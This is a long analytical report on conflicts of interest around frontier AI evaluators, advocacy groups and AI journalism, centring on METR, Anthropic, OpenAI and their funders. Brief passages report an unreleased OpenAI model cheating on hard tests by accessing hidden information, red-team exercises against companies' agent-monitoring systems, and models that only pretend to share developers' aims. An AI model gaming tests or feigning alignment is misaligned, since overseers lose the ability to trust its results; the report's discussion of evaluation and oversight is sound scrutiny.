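METR also has personal ties to both developers and funders. Christiano, who ran its parent organisation, once shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, previously worked on AI at Open Philanthropy. Joe Benton had just moved to METR from Anthropic when Amodei made his proposal, and Josh Engels had come from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

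In a report that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

METR would be hard to staff without people who have ties to the developers. Researchers who have never worked at or near a leading developer may not know where the problems are likely to be, and METR competes with the developers for the same researchers. But friendships could affect reviewers in ways that a ban on donations would not prevent. A reviewer may give a friend's explanation more credit than a stranger's, or soften a criticism to avoid awkwardness with the friend.

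METR has a different kind of conflict because it helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Accountants call this a self-review threat, where an auditor who helped design a client's system has a reason to find that it works. Whoever funds METR, it stands to lose some reputation if such policies fail.

### The accountant's test

Gyges argues that METR would fail the legal test of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with the people she was auditing, or dated one of them, would have a conflict. So would her firm if its managers had that sort of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under this standard, and recommends that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts in public.

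American rules bar an auditor of a listed company from owning any of the client's shares, and from taking part in the audit if a close relative holds certain senior finance jobs there. The rules are somewhat less strict about other ties, such as friendship. The general test for these is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement.

METR's staff might pass the rule on shares. No evidence has emerged that anyone reviewing Anthropic for METR owns its stock, though former Anthropic employees could have kept some, and METR should say whether they have. The reasonable-investor test is harder. Many investors would worry about a shared office and close friendships, and they would worry more about a colleague who had recently joined from the client if he worked on the review.

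Gyges weakens the case by merging several people into one. The post ends by imagining an auditor who lived in the client's house and whose executive married the client's sister. Karnofsky, who married Amodei's sister, ran a funder and has not run METR. Christiano, the housemate who had a role in METR's history, led its former parent. Neither is on METR's current staff list. An accounting firm would not normally have to resign an audit because of a former backer's marriage.

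The comparison with accountants also leaves out that the company being audited pays the auditor. Accountants pass the legal test despite this, so the test is not obviously stricter overall than one that METR would set for itself.

METR's published rules address part of the criticism. METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority, and it promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Under its conflict policy, staff write down the full details of any conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read those details would have "materially less trust" in the result. This closely resembles the accountant's test, except that METR's own staff make the judgment.

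*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR, are linked to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman found that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities, which fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" depended on money from their shareholders.

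Most people would trust an evaluator less if its major donors held stakes in the AI developers it assesses. METR's test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, concerns the staff who work on an assessment, but there is no good reason to leave out major donors, since they also affect readers' trust. If they are included, METR has an apparent conflict. Bak-Coleman's map cannot show how serious the conflict is, because donations of $50,000 and $10 million appear as similar lines. He built the map with a great deal of help from AI and invited people to correct it.

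Gyges has other objections that would apply equally to an evaluator with no conflicts of interest. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal power over Anthropic, which can end the arrangement whenever it likes. These are convincing reasons to doubt that METR could do a bank supervisor's job.

### Who may pay an evaluator

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it would accept money from individual employees of AI developers if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Under that limit, nearly $35.5 million of the $71 million could have come from staff of the companies it evaluates. METR's *Why donate?* shows that by late 2026 it refused all such donations.

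The change was expensive for METR because Anthropic's employees are about to become some of the largest donors in AI safety, and many of them would probably like to support it. An organisation that mainly wanted to grow with Anthropic's fortunes would have kept the old rule, so the change is better evidence against Bass's theory than a general statement about impartiality would be.

The new rule still depends on the donor's employer rather than her shareholdings. A junior engineer at Anthropic with a few thousand shares cannot donate to METR, but an early investor with shares worth billions can, as can an engineer who left last year and kept all her stock. The rule probably excludes the donors whose gifts would look worst, but a ban on donations from large shareholders would address the financial conflict more directly.

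Apollo Research, another evaluator, defends being paid by the companies it tests. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to develop like larger and more established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments outside the contract from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation.

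Payment at the market rate has some advantages over gifts. Everyone knows who the client is and what it bought, and an evaluator that earns fees needs less from donors who might own shares. But a developer can take its next contract to another evaluator. Apollo's ban on fees tied to results does not prevent this, because even without any promise from the client, an evaluator knows that a harsh report may lose it future work. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors were more lenient toward a company even when they only imagined that it had hired them.

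Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds tests of what models can do, is the most open about its money. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those from Coefficient Giving total $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a published amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 96 per cent of the published sum. Epoch also does paid work for developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as mission hedging.

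| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Refuses cash, uses free tokens | Generally asks for the market price | Accepts it for some projects |
| Donations | None from employees of leading AI companies | No grants from organisations it evaluates | Publishes those of $70,000 or more |
| Financial interests | Discloses conflicts it cannot reduce | Excludes conflicted staff from the evaluation | Owns some AI shares itself |

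Bass's chain fits Epoch much better than METR. Epoch depends on Coefficient for nearly all its donations, and its own savings rise with the industry. It does not usually judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate, so it has less opportunity to excuse inadequate ones, but a high score on one of its tests is still good publicity for a developer. Anyone can work out how much Epoch depends on Coefficient from its website in a few minutes, which nobody can do for METR.

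### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out what it looks for in an evaluator. It wants expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also wants independence, meaning that an evaluator should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the other two conditions are freedom to publish and enough access, including to how Anthropic trained its models and how its safeguards work.

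Anthropic's equity condition applies to evaluators but does not obviously extend to their donors. An evaluator could meet it while getting all its funding from Anthropic's largest shareholders. METR seems to meet the condition comfortably with respect to its own assets. Its operational independence is more debatable, because it uses free tokens from Anthropic and now also Anthropic's office and computers.

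Another Reuters report, carried by NDTV, describes three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top level, where its access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

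Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six employees work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

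These terms are considerably better than those discussed shortly before. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, partly because they feared that staff would carry secrets to rivals. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

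The right to complain about removals is valuable because a developer that hides something embarrassing risks being publicly accused of it. But to use that right, METR must be willing to annoy Anthropic, which chose METR and decides whether it stays. Protos reported in September that their agreement was to last eight weeks. If Anthropic has to renew its permission that often, METR has frequent reasons to stay on good terms with it.

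### Whether METR is lenient towards Anthropic

If METR were biased towards Anthropic, its reports on Anthropic might be gentler than its reports on OpenAI. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests specifically about Anthropic and at least four about OpenAI.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR warned that it had accepted many of Anthropic's answers in good faith and that its methods would not have caught a developer trying to game the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was fairly mild. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it thought further analysis would improve the report in places.

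METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of its models automating AI research. It published its original review and a revised one that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both was good practice because readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

METR's findings on OpenAI sound worse, but the difference reflects what METR was examining more than which developer it prefers. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information, and it investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research. An investigation of a security breach nearly always produces a more alarming report than a review of a document.

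In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing much the same at OpenAI. METR reported multiple new weaknesses at each company. These results show no sign of favouritism, though the two companies' systems differed, and the second exercise had twice as many people and came seven months later.

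The best evidence of influence on METR's wording concerns OpenAI. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at the company on the Hugging Face investigation, but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else important to them had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

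That admission is unusually frank, but the worry it describes is unrelated to donors' shares. An evaluator whose funding carried no conflicts of interest would have the same worry as long as developers could refuse it access.

A handful of reports is too few to reveal a moderate bias. A researcher using the usual statistical standard would need about 460 comparable judgements on each company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of eight percentage points, the size of the gap in the auditors' experiment. METR's reports contain many judgements, but few of them are comparable, and nobody knows the correct answers.

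Tough reports on OpenAI would not show that METR is independent, because a donor with Anthropic shares might welcome them. METR could also be lenient by not asking Anthropic a particular question, and readers could not detect that from what it published.

A more informative test would be to give the same Anthropic documents to two teams with different funding sources and keep them from talking until both had finished. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and could let it review a report that METR is also reviewing. If METR were consistently more lenient, its donors and friendships would be among the possible reasons. But a commercial firm that hopes for more work from Anthropic has its own reason to be lenient, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence of METR's independence than it might seem.

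## Policy advocacy and journalism paid for by people with stakes

METR's reviews mostly affect one company at a time, but a new law can bind the whole industry. Donors with stakes in AI developers fund some of the people who help draft such laws, campaign for them and write about them in the press.

### Fellows in government offices

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. American law allows this, and other organisations run similar programmes.

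Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows, and that a year later Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading work on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to build advanced AI. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also granted RAND $15.5 million, which RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend on AI and biosecurity as he saw fit. That September, he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

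In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal had not been final. It also said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

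Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for people who could influence AI law, and an employee of one grantee was privately promoting a specific law. The article also suggested that the law would benefit developers with ties to Open Philanthropy, but this was an inference. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules on the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not their smaller rivals. Either could be right, depending on which models need a licence and how much it costs to get one.

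Politico also reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said that June he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". This fits the inference badly, because the network's main donor had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing, but Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI had not bought any shares. Daniela Amodei's OpenAI equity was a less direct link to the side that supported licensing.

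Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might profit, regardless of who would have gained in this case. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, which is correct under the usual definition because it does not require anyone to have been influenced. His description of it as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress was less accurate, since Horizon is a nonprofit and its money came from a foundation.

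Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, but also that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Mentioning that interest would probably attract more applicants who already agreed with Open Philanthropy, even if the programme rejected nobody for disagreeing.

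To show that the money had changed a law, the article would have needed to identify a clause that a fellow wrote or advice that a senator followed, and give some reason to think a fellow with another funder would have acted differently. It did none of this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported another tie, that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

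### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

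The accusation soon appeared in a draft executive order, which blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws in states such as California and Colorado, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The draft would also have given Sacks a role in starting work on a federal standard to replace such laws. Sacks's post and the draft both made claims about motives, but neither quotation mentions a memo, a payment or a change in anyone's position.

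Some of what Sacks said about Anthropic's conduct is true. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* described its lobbying in 2025 against a federal ban on state AI laws. It is less clear that Anthropic was trying to hurt start-ups. When New York was considering its own law that year, Clark complained that the fines might endanger smaller companies. That objection also suited Anthropic, which would have had to obey the law, but a company trying to use regulation against its smaller rivals would have had little reason to raise it.

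Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's account was anonymous hearsay. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own secondary interest in how governments treat start-ups.

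He had by then widened the attack to include donors. In November 2025 he complained of "propaganda money" behind public hostility to AI, which Fortune (2025) traced mostly to effective altruists. Bass later made a similar claim about METR. Applied to donors, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule would make the donor's stake more valuable.
2. The donor pays people who argue for the rule.
3. Without the money, those people would argue for something else.
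4. So the donor's stake influences the debate.

The first premise is uncertain because stricter rules can either raise or lower a developer's value. The second is easy to check and often true, and most of the reporting on these networks is evidence for it. The third is the hardest to establish because many advocates were worried about AI before anybody paid them. A useful test would be a dispute in which the policy that would benefit the donors' shares conflicted with the advocates' stated beliefs.

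### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly offering members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety. The text leaked, so critics could argue about its provisions rather than about motives.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that this leaves out AI-powered fraud and other kinds of harm. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and get independent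 evaluations. In exchange, the federal law would replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthropic's shareholders would have had good reason to like the draft. One national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones, and the government would rarely stop a profitable model under such a high threshold. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe would see both features as defects. If advocates' views matched their donors' financial interests, groups funded by Anthropic's investors should have supported the draft or kept quiet.

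Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In a response reprinted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that passing the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He was angriest that it seemed to stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very difficult for the federal government to do so. To suspend a model, federal officials would have to show that no alternative would prevent the disaster, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.

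Three days after the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI rules in Washington, objected that the draft would let developers write and loosen their own safety standards. But it praised the access evaluators would get, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders.

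Both Encode and ARI receive money from people or organisations that have invested in Anthropic. Encode's *Donate* page rules out gifts from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies, but says ordinary employees of all those companies have given. Encode's funders also include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. In October 2026, money from Tallinn or an Anthropic engineer could therefore have been helping to pay the salary of one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

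Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has closer ties to Anthropic's investors. It accepts no corporate money, and *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network among its supporters. Omidyar announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, and Coefficient's largest donors put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy earlier granted ARI $3 million over two years, according to *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First, a political network whose advocacy arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. If funders' interests dictated what advocates said, ARI should have been one of the last groups to criticise Anthropic's bill.

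Both groups had also taken this position before Anthropic's draft appeared. Over the summer they campaigned together against a different bill because it would override state laws, as ARI described in *Over 200 state lawmakers call on Congress*. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI had argued that companies that might benefit from weak oversight must not write their own rules. Bullock was consistent too. In a July commentary, LawAI called for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers in that earlier bill, roughly what he wanted in October.

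This is decent evidence against the third premise, at least in its strong form. It would be stronger if more had been at stake, since a donor has little reason to interfere over a draft that Congress may never vote on. The groups' funders may also have disliked the draft as much as the groups did.

The case also doesn't test whether donors influence the debate by choosing which advocates to fund. Encode and ARI want strict rules for developers, which would let Anthropic stay in business. PauseAI US wants to stop the most advanced development, and Coefficient Giving has refused to fund it. According to a comment on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, Elmore explained such refusals differently in 2023, saying that many effective-altruist institutions avoided funding public calls for a pause because they could lose influence with the companies. That would be a bias towards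 developers, but it would come from wanting access, so a funder with no shares could have it too.

The draft also fits poorly with Sacks' theory. If Anthropic had expected strict regulation to protect it from competitors, it could have asked for government licences and broad powers to stop dangerous models. Instead, given the chance to write the rules, it asked for less than what two members of Congress had already proposed.

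Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the threshold came from California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. In June, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws and to reconsider the threshold. His answer is reasonable on executive power but less convincing on the override of state laws, because Anthropic's own June framework had said that Congress should override them only in return for federal rules at least as strong as the framework's.

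Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. A shareholder who wanted favourable laws could rely on the company's own lobbyists and would not need charities to make Anthropic's case.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays for them to work at established news organisations. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Tarbell therefore depends partly on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, all early investors in Anthropic.

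In October 2025, one of Tarbell's fellows wrote a story about OpenAI for NBC News. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter, and pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned, helps fund Tarbell. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes the complaint, which does not identify a mistake in the story.

According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell replied that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding mattered. This reply is weak because readers have a fair interest in knowing who pays a reporter. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledged that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as their colleagues' work. It argued that the money still amplifies their coverage, since NBC took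 on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that can't afford many reporters may cover whatever donors will pay for.

OpenAI could have made the sharper complaint that investors in Anthropic were helping to pay for reporting on Anthropic's main rival. Nobody seems to have shown that Tarbell's fellows go easier on Anthropic. Researchers could check by comparing the fellows' stories about each company with stories by other reporters at the same outlets.

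Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders do not choose or review stories, and that articles about a funder will disclose the relationship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, or in funds that specialise in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about conflicts, and nobody has to disclose a friendship.

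These rules deal well with reporters' own money but less well with the donors behind a funder. They require a disclosure in an article about Coefficient Giving but not in one about Anthropic, even though Coefficient's largest donors gave away a large stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI also funds journalism. In July 2026, it promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI funds Axios itself, having agreed in 2025 to pay for four of its local newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Local reporters write about AI less often than Tarbell's fellows do, but OpenAI is paying them directly, whereas Anthropic's investors fund Tarbell through foundations.

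### Political funds and demands for donors' names

People with stakes in AI also pay for campaigns against regulation. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

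The capture argument is stronger for this fund than for ARI or Encode. Brockman and the investors pay for the campaign and would probably gain from lighter rules, and the fund would hardly exist without them. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, more than eight times Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to ARI. The backers may still sincerely believe that heavy regulation would be bad for the country. But voters can easily see that such a fund represents its backers, while an advocacy group depends on being seen as independent of its funders.

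Meta also put $65 million into politics for the 2026 elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter quoted by thezvi.

OpenAI has tried to find out who pays its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed nonprofits including Encode, which had supported part of Musk's case against the company. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to him at home, and that OpenAI used it to request his private messages about SB 53. Asking whether a rival funds a critic is legitimate, and research on conflicts of interest depends on such questions. But requesting messages with legislators about a bill goes well beyond requesting a list of donors, and a small charity may decide that criticising OpenAI isn't worth the legal bills.

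### Employees who speak while holding shares

Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Employees who discuss AI policy usually have shares in their employer as well as a salary to lose.

Until 2024 OpenAI could use former employees' equity to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

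Few former employees criticised OpenAI in public in the years before this episode, but their silence is poor evidence that they approved of the company, since many of them stood to lose a great deal by speaking.

The 1,134 people who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July 2026 took a much smaller risk, because they signed as a large group and no known agreement made their shares depend on staying silent. Two months later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down, so the signatories from Anthropic held a position close to his.

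NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone.

Costly speech is better evidence of sincerity because fewer insincere people would choose it. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that an employee who warns about AI believes what she says. If 40 per cent of believers would sign an open letter, and 20 per cent of the others would sign to look concerned, her signature raises the probability to two-thirds:

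0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose 2 per cent of believers would resign and give up unvested shares, but only 0.1 per cent of the others:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 0.95

These percentages are invented, but they show why one resignation can be more persuasive than a signature. The resignation is much less persuasive if the employee was about to leave anyway, was already rich, or has an offer from a competitor to replace her shares. She may also gain admiration from friends who share her fears, and even if she is completely sincere, she may be wrong about AI.

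Executives are harder to judge because they make so many statements. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, advised policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously but to remember his large financial stake. Amodei pointed out in his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, that he had publicly argued for letting the government block model releases in June 2026, when that was still a fairly radical position. He also said Anthropic had wanted a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

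Those statements are some evidence of what Anthropic wants, since its opponents attacked it for them. But the draft bill that Anthropic was prepared to put before Congress made the blocking power very hard to use. When a company's public essays and legislative drafts differ, the drafts are usually better evidence of what it wants, because a lawmaker could turn them into law.

A statement that suits the speaker's finances is not evidence of dishonesty. An Anthropic engineer who opposes a pause may have thought about it carefully and might hold the same view if she owned no shares. But listeners can't learn much from her saying so, because an engineer who cared only about her shares would say the same thing.

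## Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest. An Anthropic engineer who argues against a pause in AI development, for example, can tell her listeners that she owns shares in the company. Recusal goes further, because the conflicted person withdraws from the decision, but both remedies leave the stake in place.

A disclosure rule has to specify who reports an interest, to whom, by when and in how much detail. Disclosure can range from a programme officer telling her manager that she has a connection to a developer to her publishing the value of her husband's shares before the grant goes out. A recusal rule has to specify who withdraws, from which decisions, and who decides instead. An officer who leaves the room for the vote on a grant still influences the decision if she wrote the recommendation.

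### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships between its staff and grantees in its public accounts of grants. It then stopped publishing these disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. The statement about Karnofsky's engagement, attached to the OpenAI grant, is still published.

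Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. Its views on what was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a fair concern for romances and friendships, which the other person may not want a foundation to announce, but much less so for shares. A grantmaker can report that an officer is close to someone at a grantee without naming either of them, although in a field this small some readers would guess who they are.

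After the change, staff who investigated grants still had to tell the approvers about relevant relationships. No tie led automatically to recusal, and some critics have said that Open Philanthropy let conflicted staff stay involved in decisions. By 2025, however, its policy let the legal team require an investigator to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The choice depended on how strong the conflict was, how likely it was to cause bias, and whether anyone suitable could take over.

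Open Philanthropy defended its approach by arguing that if it ruled out grants with a personal connection, it would miss some of its best opportunities. That is a good argument against banning such grants, but recusal only changes who decides on them. The better argument against automatic recusal is that the replacement may know much less about the subject. In 2017, at least two of the technical advisors who could have helped a replacement evaluate OpenAI worked there themselves.

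Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of this system. Investigators must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, which covers family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The policy now also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a director's duty of loyalty to the grantee can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It suggests they attend board meetings as observers instead. Under the current policy, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would have needed an exception.

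The rules on investments are harder to assess. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary does not name the companies. A ban on trading also does not by itself stop staff from keeping shares they already own. Unless the internal rules make an exception, it could stop an officer from selling the shares that give her a conflict.

Coefficient Giving's policy, like Open Philanthropy's, covers only the private interests of individuals. A programme officer could therefore follow every rule in it without anyone recording that the main donors' foundation apparently holds Anthropic shares.

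### How much detail is enough

Karnofsky has been more open about his conflict than the policy he worked under required, at least in conversation, but his written disclosures were less consistent. One forum post didn't mention that his wife owned a lot of Anthropic equity, because he assumed readers knew. After complaints, he edited the post to disclose that equity and her OpenAI equity, which he had also left out. He declined to give the exact amount because he thought readers already had enough context.

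He was right that readers didn't need an exact figure, which would have gone out of date with every funding round, but they did need a rough idea, such as a percentage or a range. Anthropic was worth $60 billion when he joined it, so each 1 per cent was worth $600 million, and "significant equity" could have meant a few million dollars or a few billion.

Securities law eventually required Anthropic to disclose its founders' stakes. Each founder was to keep about 3.2 per cent of the company's class A shares after the listing, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian summary of press reports on the filing. By then Karnofsky had left both grantmaking and the think tank where he advised on policy, so the disclosure came too late to be useful to the people who had most needed it.

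### Rules for researchers and officials

The US rules for federally funded health research are much more exact. *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (eCFR, 2011), which covers research done under contract, requires investigators to disclose much the same interests as MIT's policy does, including a spouse's holdings and any shares in an unlisted company. For a listed company, the threshold is $5,000 of pay and shares combined. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sets the same thresholds for research grants.

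A researcher must disclose her financial interests to her institution by the time it submits the proposal, update the disclosure every year, and report any new interest within 30 days. The rule for contracts mentions marriage as one way of acquiring an interest. An official at the institution decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, the institution must adopt a management plan before it spends any of the research funding. The plan might appoint an independent monitor, change the study's design, remove her from part of the work, or require her to sell her shares.

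If a researcher failed to disclose a conflict in time, the institution has 120 days after establishing this to review whether the research was biased. If it finds bias, it must tell the funder how much harm the bias did and how the institution will repair it. Open Philanthropy's and Coefficient's published policies include no comparable review, though a grantmaker could carry one out on its own records fairly cheaply.

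The institution must also post certain details online or send them within five business days to anyone who asks, according to eCFR. These include the researcher's name and role, the company, the kind of interest and its approximate value. The rule has a loophole for unlisted shares, because the institution may state that their value cannot readily be determined. Someone with Anthropic shares might have tried to use this loophole before the company listed, though its funding rounds gave a reasonable measure of their value.

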